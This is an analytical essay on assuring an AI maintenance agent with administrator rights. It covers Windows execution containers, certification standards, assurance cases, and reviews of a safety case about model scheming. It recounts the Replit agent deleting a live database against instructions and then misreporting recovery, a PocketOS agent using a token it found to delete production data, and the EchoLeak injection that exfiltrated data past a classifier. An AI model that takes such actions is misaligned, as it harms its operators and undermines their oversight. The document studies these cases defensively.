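Microsoft's first step, described in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), was a preview in which an agent runs under its own standard account, separate from the user's. Ordinary Windows permissions then apply to the agent, and the system can distinguish its actions from the user's. The agent also gets a "workspace", a separate session with its own desktop and a limited view of what the user is doing.

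This addresses a weakness that Li and colleagues found in all three coding agents, where one process could read secrets such as access keys from another process of the same user. The feature is off by default, and an administrator who turns it on does so for everyone who uses the machine. In the first preview, agents could then still read and change six folders in the user's profile (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos), where many people keep most of their important files. From December 2025, preview versions asked the user before opening the folders to an agent, and let the user always allow or always refuse a particular agent.

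Microsoft warns on its support page that the models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs" and that injected instructions are a danger. It also sets out principles for agents on Windows, such as keeping a tamper-evident log that lets Windows verify what an agent did, and granting permissions that are specific and expire. These are the right principles, but publishing them is not evidence that the preview product follows them.

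The more substantial guard is Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on 7 October 2026. A developer or administrator writes a policy that lists the files and network destinations a program may use, and MXC runs the program in a container that enforces the policy. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent updating a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the production server's configuration, but not change it. The container is meant to block any change to the configuration, even if the agent decides that making one is the fastest way to finish. The agent cannot edit the policy.

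Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes several kinds of container. One confines a process within the user's own session, which suits coding agents because it is fast. Another runs the agent in a separate session under its own account. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines with a hardware-backed boundary, partly because research shows language models getting better at escaping sandboxes.

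MXC adds the check that Li and colleagues found missing, because a limit on the process covers both the file tool and the shell. However, the developer decides whether to contain a single tool, a plugin, the harness or the entire agent. If the developer contains only the shell, the agent again has a check on one route but not the other. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes the controls in optional terms: tool calls can run in containers, and human confirmation can remain part of the workflow.

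During the June preview, Microsoft warned on the project's page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It said that some of the policies its toolkit generated were too permissive, and that Windows did not yet support lists of forbidden paths or filtering by network host. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of personal notes on the project, reports that the team removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the release. According to the notes, Windows now enforces forbidden paths, but no container technology changed when the team removed the warning, and the virtual-machine options were still experimental. The author still treats MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker.

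Removing a warning is not evidence that MXC has become more secure. The company would want to see what Microsoft tested, what it found and which of the old gaps it closed. Until then, MXC is a well-placed security control, but its strength is uncertain.

Someone at the company using MXC also has to write the policy. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that when MXC was released, Microsoft planned to let administrators manage its containers "soon" through Intune, its service for managing company computers. By late November, *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) had discussed those policies for administrators. Central management would suit a company with 10,000 machines, but a mistake in the policy would reach all of them.

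According to the personal notes, MXC can also draft a policy by recording what a trusted program accesses as it runs. The draft permits what the program did, which may differ from what it should be allowed to do. If the program opened the payroll folder during the recording, for example, the draft would permit that, so a person still has to validate the draft.

A container that lets the agent write only to "scratch" provides almost everything the company needs to support its claim about deletion. A list of permitted network destinations does less to protect confidential data, because the agent can send a customer list to a permitted address. MXC does not determine whether the operator would approve of an action.

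### Three failures and the guards they lacked

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent on Replit, a programming platform. He had told it repeatedly to make no further changes, but it ran a command that deleted his live database. The command could do this because the agent had the same access to live data as to test data. Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, the kind of defence that fails all three of Anderson's requirements. A separate development database would have made the command harmless, and Replit announced one afterwards. An agent's own description of the damage is also poor evidence, like its transcript, and in this case the agent wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

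PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the provider stored the volume's backups with it. No attacker was involved. The agent wrongly guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment.

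That guess did so much damage because the token, created for managing internet domain names, authorised every operation on the account, including deletion. A token limited to domain names would have prevented the loss, and so would a waiting period before the provider carried out a deletion. A backup that could not be deleted with the token would have made recovery routine.

A container on the developer's machine might not have prevented the deletion, because it took place on the provider's servers. A local guard would have intercepted only a network request, and if the agent needed the provider for its ordinary work, the provider's address would have been on the list of permitted destinations. The maintenance agent has the same problem whenever it uses a cloud service, because the company's proof about "scratch" covers only files on the company's own machines.

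The third case, EchoLeak, was a flaw that could expose confidential data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers office workers' questions using their email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, the model could follow the instructions and put confidential data in the web address of an image. The employee's software would then request the image automatically, sending the data out without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers.

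Here the model mistakenly treated an outsider's email as instructions. The mistake was dangerous because Copilot was allowed to read whatever the employee could read, and the automatic image request could send that data out. Microsoft had a classifier that screened for injected instructions, but the researchers got past it. An information-flow guard like the one in FIDES would have blocked any request that carried content from private documents to an outside address, without needing to recognise the attack.

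In all three cases, the effective guard is fairly simple and doesn't depend on a better model. One belongs in the database's permissions, another in the hosting provider's tokens, and the third in the software that displays the answer, so a company that had carefully sandboxed the agent's process could still have suffered all three.

### What incident reports leave out

*Microsoft on securing the agentic insider*, a post from October 2026, refers to a growing number of publicly disclosed incidents of this kind in the preceding months. This growth doesn't necessarily mean that agents are becoming less reliable, because they may also be taking more actions. If reports tripled in a year while actions increased tenfold, the rate of reported failures would fall by 70%. Calculating the actual rate would require the total number of privileged actions agents took, which the accounts of these three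 incidents don't include.

Published incident reports can't show how many failures went unreported. The same set of reports is compatible with a real total ten times the reported one, if one harmful action in ten becomes public, or 1,000 times the reported one, if only one in 1,000 does.

Some failures are much more likely to be discovered than others. People soon notice when a production database is gone. When an agent leaks a document, the original is still there, so the company may never learn that anyone else has a copy. Deletions may therefore be prominent in the news more because people notice them than because agents often cause them. Even a company that discovers a leak may not disclose it unless the law or an angry customer forces it to.

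The company can get better evidence from its own machines by counting every privileged action in a log that the agent cannot change. It can also estimate how many failures its staff miss by planting harmless ones, such as deletions of dummy files outside "scratch". If the staff notice 12 out of 20, they are probably missing about 40% of similar failures. The company has no estimate for kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

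## What certification rules would require

DO-178C and the Common Criteria are the two established certification regimes closest to what the company with the maintenance agent needs. Aviation authorities use DO-178C to demand evidence that flight software works before it flies, and the Common Criteria covers security products such as firewalls and smart cards. Neither is required for an agent that frees disk space, but both set out evidence that regulators have accepted for years, so the company can check which of their requirements a language model could meet.

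### DO-178C and the guard

RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published the same text as ED-12C. Regulators accept it as one way to show that aircraft software meets their rules. Engineers first assess how severely the failure of a function would affect the aircraft. That severity determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer has to meet.

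| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
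| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

At the upper levels, the developer breaks each requirement down until a programmer could write the code from it without further information. All code must trace to a requirement, and every requirement must trace to code and a test. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. If some code never ran, either a test or requirement is missing or the code has no purpose.

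The company's guard could meet all these requirements. Suppose it permits a deletion only if the file is in "scratch", a snapshot covers the file, and the agent is under its daily limit. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but level A requires only four tests of this decision. All three conditions hold in one test, and exactly one fails in each of the others. Together, the tests show that each condition can change the decision by itself.

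### Holding a language model to the same duties

Engineers can't trace a model's weights to requirements. They can trace the harness and the code that multiplies the model's matrices, because people wrote both for a stated purpose. DO-178C has a category for data that software reads, such as a table of settings for one type of aircraft. A developer might try to put the weights in that category, but would then have to show that their values are correct. That is possible for a setting such as fuel capacity, which anyone can look up, but no requirement determines what any one of several billion weights should be.

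A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, came to much the same view. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is the committee's analysis of why developers can't rely on existing standards for AI. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for a meeting with the US regulator, summarises the problem: people cannot directly understand a learned model's complex design, and the details that training produces do not trace directly to the function's purpose.

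The company also has no requirement at the top of the chain for the claim that the agent takes only actions its operator would approve. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) points out that certification regimes require correct and complete specifications before a system operates, and argues that this assumption no longer holds for AI systems.

A language model can meet a statement coverage requirement too easily, because the software that runs it performs largely the same multiplications whatever the prompt. A single prompt may execute nearly every statement in that software, so the developer could report almost complete coverage after one test that revealed very little about the model's decisions.

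A stricter rule might require tests that turn each of the network's units on and off, but those tests would reach very few of the possible combinations of states. Coverage would also no longer help engineers find missing requirements. When tests never run a line of code, an engineer can look for a requirement that was left out. But a unit that never turns on has no requirement attached to it, so the engineer wouldn't know what to look for.

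To prevent unintended functions, DO-178C requires developers to remove any code that no requirement explains, or to justify keeping it. By that standard, almost everything a general-purpose model can do is unintended. The company wants the model for disk maintenance, but it can also write sonnets and attack software, and these abilities are not in separate parts that an engineer could delete. Inspection may also miss a function that someone planted deliberately, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that backdoors can be made undetectable.

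Change control is the requirement the company can come closest to meeting with a language model. The company can freeze the weights, standing instructions, sampling settings and harness, and record the exact version of each. If it rents the model, it needs a supplier that will keep one version unchanged. It also has to freeze or control the agent's saved notes, because an agent that rewrites its notes can change its behaviour without any change to the weights.

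When engineers change conventional code, they analyse which functions the change can affect and retest those. Training a language model further can adjust weights that it uses for every answer, so nobody can show that its handling of security updates, for example, is unaffected. The company would have to repeat all its tests after each update, as Littlewood recommends after any fix, and updates might come every few months.

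### The Common Criteria

DO-178C mainly addresses accidental mistakes, while the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) address deliberate attacks. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor writes a security target, which lists the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the functions that counter the threats. An independent laboratory evaluates the product against the security target, and a national body issues the certificate.

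The evidence can follow one of seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1, which requires basic testing of what the product does, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design. A higher level means stronger evidence for the vendor's claim, even if that claim is modest. Windows 2000 was certified at EAL4 in 2002 against requirements that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual or accidental attempts at a breach. A buyer who read only "EAL4" would have expected far more protection. A similar assumption for the maintenance agent would exclude the malicious ticket from the evaluation.

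A laboratory could evaluate a fixed version of the whole agent at the lowest level, EAL1, where the work is mostly testing and a search for publicly known weaknesses. From EAL2 up, the vendor must also describe the product's design and how its parts enforce the security functions. If a model is supposed to ignore instructions in tickets, nobody can describe how its parts make it do so.

The evaluators' attack tests are better suited to a model. Evaluators rate an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs, and the certificate records how strong an attacker the product withstood. This record makes a failed attack informative. But a model's rating can quickly go out of date, as Claude Opus 5's results did when Gray Swan built a stronger attacker.

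The sensible choice is to have the laboratory evaluate only the guard and treat the model as an untrusted user of it. Requiring the guard to refuse every deletion outside scratch is an ordinary access-control requirement. The certificate would apply only to the evaluated version and settings, so an administrator who turned on a bypass mode would be running an uncertified configuration. Small changes to the guard need an impact report, and large ones need a new evaluation. The model can change every month without affecting the certificate, provided the guard and the assumptions behind its evaluation stay the same.

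### Aviation's rules for learned components

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that the safety case for machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats AI as a new challenge because AI gains its performance by learning. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that adaptation may weaken a system's original safety profile, and it holds the designer and developer responsible, "not the AI itself". The roadmap is a plan of work and does not set requirements that a developer could certify a system against.

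The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Its August 2025 draft covers only models that learned from labelled examples and no longer change, and it doesn't allow them in functions above level C. This cap fits what testing can show. Aviation guidance allows a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, and roughly 300,000 failure-free hours would support that rate at 95% confidence. A hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would log that many hours in a year. The target for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, is far too low to verify by testing.

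The draft would not cover even a frozen language model, because developers train today's models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from a score. The committee is leaving that technique to a later issue. The draft also excludes information security, so even a narrow model that complied with it would have no assurance against inputs written to fool it.

The committee received about 1,800 comments on its first ballot and had aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, along with a separate report on information security. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due in mid-2027.

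The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in replacing the requirements that a learned model can't meet. Its main idea, "learning assurance", moves much of the scrutiny from the code to the training data. In a September status paper, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions it is meant to handle. The developer has to show that the data represent those conditions and that the model works on new cases from them.

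This suits narrow functions like those in the worked examples of EASA's 2024 concept paper, which include a camera system that guides landings and software that finds damage in X-ray images. For the landing system, a developer can list the altitudes, approach angles and weather, and check that the data cover them. Defining even these domains takes work, and developers had no further guidance on how to do it, so researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed a tabular language for it in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

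The company could fill in some rows of such a table for its tickets, such as language, length and sender. But the important properties are the ticket's meaning and what it is intended to make the agent do, and these have no obvious scale or limits. A malicious ticket of average length, in polite English and from a known customer, would be inside the declared domain on all of those rows.

EASA published its proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 as aviation's response to the EU AI Act. They set general standards for AI that assists people or works with them. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for later, according to the news site Unmanned Airspace. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA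 had not published its responses as of September.

EASA's guidance is moving ahead of its rules. The 2024 concept paper postponed language models to a later issue. In June 2026, EASA published a proposed new issue, open for comment until 12 August, that adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit knowledge, and automation with no person present (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the draft, reports that it allows off-the-shelf language models only for specific jobs in defined settings, with strict limits on how critical the function may be. If so, the draft comes closer than the other aviation documents discussed here to covering general-purpose language models. A developer might get one approved to suggest radio frequencies, but that approval would be much narrower than permission to do whatever a ticket seems to need.

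EASA's approach to tools is more useful to the company. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently checks its output. If people rely on the output unchecked, the tool needs qualification to a degree that matches the risk. A model that writes a scheduler might not need qualification if engineers then verify the scheduler. The maintenance agent's guard fully checks whether a deletion is inside "scratch", but nothing checks whether the deletion was a good idea.

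### ISO and IEC on functional safety

Outside aviation, many industries start from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic systems that keep equipment safe. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at the top three of its four safety levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more permissive. It bases its guidance on what the AI does in the system and how well existing methods can deal with it.

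The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. They are not sufficient for the second, but engineers can identify the properties a component needs and methods to establish that it has them. Nobody can yet do this for the third. A small learned policy for choosing cache contents might qualify for the second class, but a general-purpose language model that decides which files a company needs seems clearly to belong to the third.

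TR 5469 also distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI outside it that can still affect safety, for instance by making the safety function act more often. When an agent runs behind a guard, the guard is the safety function and the agent is outside it. TR 5469 is informative and sets no requirements, so nobody can comply with it. Its follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to turn the approach into requirements, with guidance and examples. Both cover functional safety in general, and neither is a scheme for certifying a language model with administrator rights.

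### Official advice on privileged agents

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these settings, that people should oversee the AI, and that the equipment should fail safely if the AI goes wrong. The advice doesn't cover office machines, but it would apply if some of the company's 10,000 machines controlled a factory.

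NIST is adapting its existing catalogue of security controls, such as limiting privileges and keeping logs, for AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", which are selections of controls tailored to particular uses of AI, with separate ones for single agents and groups of agents. The work was still at an early stage in January 2026, when NIST asked the public for information about how to secure agents. An overlay would give the company a good checklist. An auditor could confirm, for example, that the agent's log is protected, but this would not show how often the agent deletes the wrong file.

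### The record of certified aircraft

All these rules mainly produce evidence of how carefully the developers worked. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, and nobody has shown that meeting the 71 objectives achieves the one-in-a-billion target. A sceptic can fairly ask why a regulator should accept this evidence instead of a measured failure rate.

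Supporters can point out that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that its software met its requirements, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Engineers verify the software mostly through code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. These methods are slow and expensive, but they seem to work, and a regulator would be foolish to drop them just because nobody can explain the exact failure rate.

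The record of certified aircraft software supports certifying a language model by similar means much less strongly. People designed that software from requirements and could understand how it worked. A developer who follows the same process without both of those conditions is not repeating what worked. Most aircraft software also doesn't accept free text from untrusted people.

Bloomfield and Rushby attribute past aircraft failures to the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the engineers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor, so the software could meet its requirements and still contribute to a crash. Deciding what a system should do is thus the weakest step even in aviation, which has trained pilots and decades of experience, and it is most of the problem for the maintenance agent.

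A model's supplier is also limited in what it can certify for the company using the model. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in one of them, because the hazards depend on the setting. The supplier of a general-purpose model doesn't know whether the model will answer letters or delete backups, so the company would have to do the hazard analysis itself.

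Engineers faced a similar problem when they wanted to use commercial software of unknown quality in critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby note that their approach to AI closely resembles the methods developed then. Both put checks around the component and claim as little as possible for the component itself. Under this approach, the company would spend its certification budget on the guard and treat the model as untrusted.

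## Putting the evidence into one assurance case

Suppose the company has a machine-checked proof about its guard, a long test record, a report from a team that attacked the agent, and a log that the agent can't change. None of these alone establishes any of the three claims. The proof, for example, doesn't cover a machine with the wrong version of the guard installed. The company also needs an assurance case, a document that sets out how the evidence supports each claim and what else must be true for the claim to hold. *Assurance Cases* (Stroud, 2026) traces the idea to the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Offshore operators in Britain have since had to submit a case showing that they have identified the major hazards and reduced the risks.

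### How Assurance 2.0 works

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a strict version of the method, called Assurance 2.0. The case starts with a claim, which must be either true or false. An argument breaks the claim into subclaims, and breaks those down further until each one rests on evidence or a stated assumption. Each step should be deductive, so that if everything below a claim is true, the claim must be true too. This often requires a side-claim, such as "this list of parts is complete".

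A defeater is a stated reason why a claim or a step might be wrong. Before the case is finished, the author has to refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for this because they regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main dangers in assurance. Confirmation bias is a risk because people who write a case usually want the system to go into service.

The method also separates what somebody measured from what they would like to conclude. "The attack team failed for a month" is a measurement, and "the agent is hard to attack" is a conclusion. One way to weigh the evidence *E* for a conclusion *C* is the ratio

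P(*E* if *C* is true) / P(*E* if *C* is false).

Suppose a secure agent would always survive the month. If the team would break half of all insecure agents, the ratio is 2, and a company that started with even odds should now put the odds that its agent is secure at 2 to 1. If the team would break 99% of insecure agents, the ratio is 100. A month without a successful attack can therefore be weak or strong evidence of security. The company rarely knows which, because nobody has measured the team's success rate on a large set of insecure agents.

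### The case for the maintenance agent

| Claim | Main evidence | What else must be true | Strongest defeater | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never deletes a file outside "scratch" | Proof about the guard | Every deletion goes through the guard, and the kernel works | A route that nobody listed | High |
| Never sends confidential data out | Data tracking outside the model | Labels and the list of destinations are right | A confidential file that staff released by mistake | Fairly high, apart from stated leaks |
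| Only takes actions its operator would approve | Tests and attack experiments | Test tickets resemble real ones, and the model stays the same | A ticket written to fool this model | Moderate in ordinary use, and not measurable against new attacks |

The engineer first makes the deletion claim precise: no process that the agent starts removes a file outside "scratch" while the machines run the listed versions of the guard, kernel and settings. This claim splits into two subclaims: the guard refuses every forbidden deletion, and every deletion goes through the guard. The induction proof supports the first subclaim. On his page at the research institute SRI, John Rushby treats such a proof as one item of evidence, because it only relates one formal model to another. Other parts of the case have to show that the model matches the real program, that the formal specification matches the intended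 one, that the verified version is the one in use, and that the proof tools are sound. To check the version, the company could collect a checksum of the guard from all 10,000 machines every night.

The second subclaim depends on the side-claim that the company has found every route by which the agent could delete a file. This is the weakest part of the case, because testers can only try the routes they think of.

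If the argument is deductive, the claim can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the doubt about the claim is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises, even if those doubts are related. Suppose the engineers put their doubt at 0.1% for the proof and its tools, 0.5% for the installed versions, 2% for the kernel and 5% for a missed route. The sum is 7.6%, so confidence in the claim is at least 92.4%. Halving the doubt about the proof would raise this minimum by 0.05 percentage points, while halving the doubt about missed routes would raise it by 2.5. These figures are hypothetical, but engineers should probably spend some of their time looking for missed routes instead of perfecting the proof.

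The 7.6% is the doubt about the whole argument, not a failure rate, because any route the engineers missed would be present on all 10,000 machines.

### Confidentiality with stated leaks

A guard like FIDES supports the confidentiality claim by tracking what the agent has read and blocking free text to outsiders once the agent has read anything confidential. The claim depends on correct labels, and nobody can label millions of files reliably. The company can avoid much of this problem by treating every file as confidential until a person releases it. The main remaining danger is that someone releases the wrong file, such as a price list with the payroll on a hidden sheet.

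The guard still lets some information through, and the case should state how much. Suppose the agent may send outsiders only eight fixed messages, such as "your ticket is closed", and at most 20 a day to any one outsider, counted across all machines. Choosing one of eight messages conveys at most three bits, so an attacker who controlled the model completely could extract about 60 bits a day. Extracting a one-megabyte customer list would take about 365 years, but extracting a 128-bit cryptographic key would take three days. The company can accept the customer list leak as a residual risk, but it has to keep keys where the agent can't read them.

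The calculation leaves out timing, since the agent could also signal by choosing when to send. Sending all messages in fixed batches would remove most of that signal. An attacker with ten accounts also gets ten times as much information. Even so, the company has replaced the claim that information never leaks with a limit on how much can leak, which it can calculate and enforce without trusting the model.

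### Operator approval

The company has no specification of what an operator would approve, so it can't prove the original claim and has to replace it with one it can test by counting. One version is that, in ordinary use, an operator would reject fewer than one in 10,000 of the agent's actions. If people review 30,000 randomly chosen actions and reject none, the result supports this claim at 95% confidence. The review would take about 500 hours at one minute per action. Even if the claim is true, it allows up to 100 bad actions a day.

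This evidence also goes out of date whenever the model changes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a model's supplier may update it in ways the system's owner can't control. They also describe arguments by comparison, which only require the system to be no worse than what it replaces. To make this comparison, the company could give the same tickets to its human administrators and have reviewers judge both sets of actions without knowing who took them. This is often fairer than asking whether the agent is perfect, but the administrators haven't been certified either.

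A separate subclaim has to cover attackers. It can state what the attack experiments found, but not a failure rate for future attacks. The company should run its own attacks instead of relying only on its supplier's results. British nuclear practice, as Stroud describes it, requires both evidence from the manufacturer and separate checks by others, and the same use of a technique can't count toward both.

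### Changing the task to get a stronger claim

To show that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to argue that its core by design doesn't contain enough fissile material. This is a much stronger argument than an estimate of how unlikely a meltdown is to bring the fuel into a dangerous arrangement. They make a similar point about driverless shuttle buses. A bus on a public road needs AI to recognise pedestrians and other vehicles, but a bus on its own closed track doesn't, so conventional software can keep it safe.

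The company can change its agent in the same way. Suppose the agent may delete only old installers, and only if the supplier still offers an identical copy for download. A guard can check both conditions. The claim about approval then splits into two much easier claims: the operator approves of this rule, and the agent never breaks it. A person can consider the rule once, and an engineer can prove that the guard enforces it. The model still chooses which installers to delete and when, but if it chooses badly, the company only has to download the installer again.

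Removing a permission can do the same for confidentiality. If the process that reads payroll files has no network access and can't pass data to any process that does, the company no longer has to judge what the agent writes about those files.

The agent will also do less. It can no longer clear old logs, so a person has to handle the tickets that need it. The company can replay last month's tickets to find out what share the installers would have solved. The narrower agent is an easy choice if that share is nine in ten, but if it is one in ten, the company has made the agent safe mainly by having it do very little.

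### How much credit should the model get?

The case so far relies on the model's good behaviour only for operator approval. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, would keep that reliance as small as possible. They want engineers to focus on using AI safely rather than on making the AI itself safe. Training reduces a language model's harmful outputs, but they think it will never eliminate them, because the model has huge numbers of defects that are each very rare. They would treat the model as an untrusted black box and surround it with checks, partitions and fail-safe mechanisms. In their longer report, they call this the dependability perspective.

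One objection is that a guard sometimes has to interpret the situation. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, and a guard for the audit logs would have to account for what auditors want. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that in such cases "the guard itself may use AI". For systems that are mostly a language model, they also expect checking to involve more AI.

Their answer is to use several layers, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift, and a strongly assured shutdown system is the last resort. The limitation system does not need such strong assurance, because its purpose is to make shutdowns rare. A second language model could fill this middle role for the company by questioning doubtful deletions. But the nuclear design works because the last layer prevents the worst outcome. The company's last layer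 protects files outside "scratch" but not the audit logs inside it.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the main alternative the trustworthiness perspective. Its supporters count evidence about the model itself: how its developers trained it, how it performs in evaluations, and what researchers can learn from its internal workings. The best argument for this view is that the model is often the only component that can tell a sensible request from a harmful one. Better judgement in the model prevents harm that no fixed rule would catch, and developers have measured large improvements. A case that doesn't count this evidence treats a model that fails one attack in 20 the same as one that fails one in 1,000.

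In its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked sufficient ability in at least one of these.

Six outside reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to examine this case, working about a day a week for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case's clear structure but finds that it doesn't show that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost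 more than $460 million. Both accidents happened without stealth, through access to a privileged route and the failure of ordinary controls. An agent that installs updates on 10,000 machines has that kind of access.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case covered only the model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and they noted that developers are deliberately improving some of these, so it should state what observation would invalidate it. These are serious problems with one case, but they mostly show that the company has to connect evidence about a model to what the model can do on the company's machines, not that such evidence is worthless.

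A later analysis, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), adds controls around the model to arguments taken from DeepMind's case. With these controls, many defeaters that would invalidate an argument from inability alone matter less. However, continued use of an agent may still change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. The analysis rates this open defeater as high and treats it as one that better evidence cannot resolve. The company's operators, for example, could easily stop checking deletions after a year of good ones.

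### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called guaranteed safe AI. In their abstract, quoted by Bloomfield and Rushby, they promise "high-assurance quantitative guarantees" from three components. A world model describes how actions change the world, a formal specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model. The approach is attractive because the guarantee concerns effects in the world, and because a powerful AI can do the hard work of finding the proof without anyone having to trust the AI.

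The deletion claim is a small example. Its world model describes how each operation changes the files, its specification forbids deletions outside "scratch", and a proof checker does the verification. Proving operator approval would require a world model that includes what the auditors will ask for next spring.

Bloomfield and Rushby object that the proposal covers only three of the eight steps in ordinary safety engineering. It leaves out finding the hazards, checking that the requirements deal with them, and building the overall assurance case, which they consider the hardest and most error-prone steps. Those steps are meant to find hazards such as the agent overwriting files, which the deletion claim doesn't forbid. In 2025 they also called such proposals "speculative".

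The UK research agency ARIA has since backed the idea with a £59 million programme, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand for developing specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the abilities the strand was meant to produce. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

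His successor, Ammann, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. Ammann moves the £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof, puts cybersecurity first, and acknowledges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann also partly accepts Bloomfield and Rushby's objection, expecting trust to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI produces more of the proofs. The programme is therefore developing ways for people to write and audit these specifications and assumptions. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

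The word "speculative" still fits a world model that includes auditors and customers, but it no longer fits the proofs themselves, since Claude proved properties of 123 libraries little more than a year after Bloomfield and Rushby used the word. ARIA's move towards firewalls and other software suggests that the approach will succeed first where the world to be modelled is mostly software.

The company's choice among the three positions hardly matters for the deletion claim, because all of them are compatible with a proved guard. For operator approval, only the trustworthiness approach offers much evidence, and that evidence can't support a claim that something will never happen. It would be reasonable to count the model's measured performance as evidence only where the company can undo a mistake.

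### When one model checks another

The company might add a second model to review the agent's actions. If the agent makes a bad decision once in 10,000 actions and the reviewer misses one bad decision in 100, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect one bad action in a million, or one a day. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(agent fails) × P(reviewer misses it, given that the agent failed).

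The second factor may be much larger than one in 100, because the cases that fool the agent may also fool the reviewer. Suppose half the agent's mistakes come from tickets that mislead both models, and the reviewer misses one in 100 of the rest. About one action in 20,000 will then be bad, or 50 a day.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives good reason to expect this. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They agree substantially more often when they share a developer or base architecture, and also when both are more accurate. Buying the reviewer from a different company should therefore reduce shared errors, but some of that benefit may be lost if both models are among the best available.

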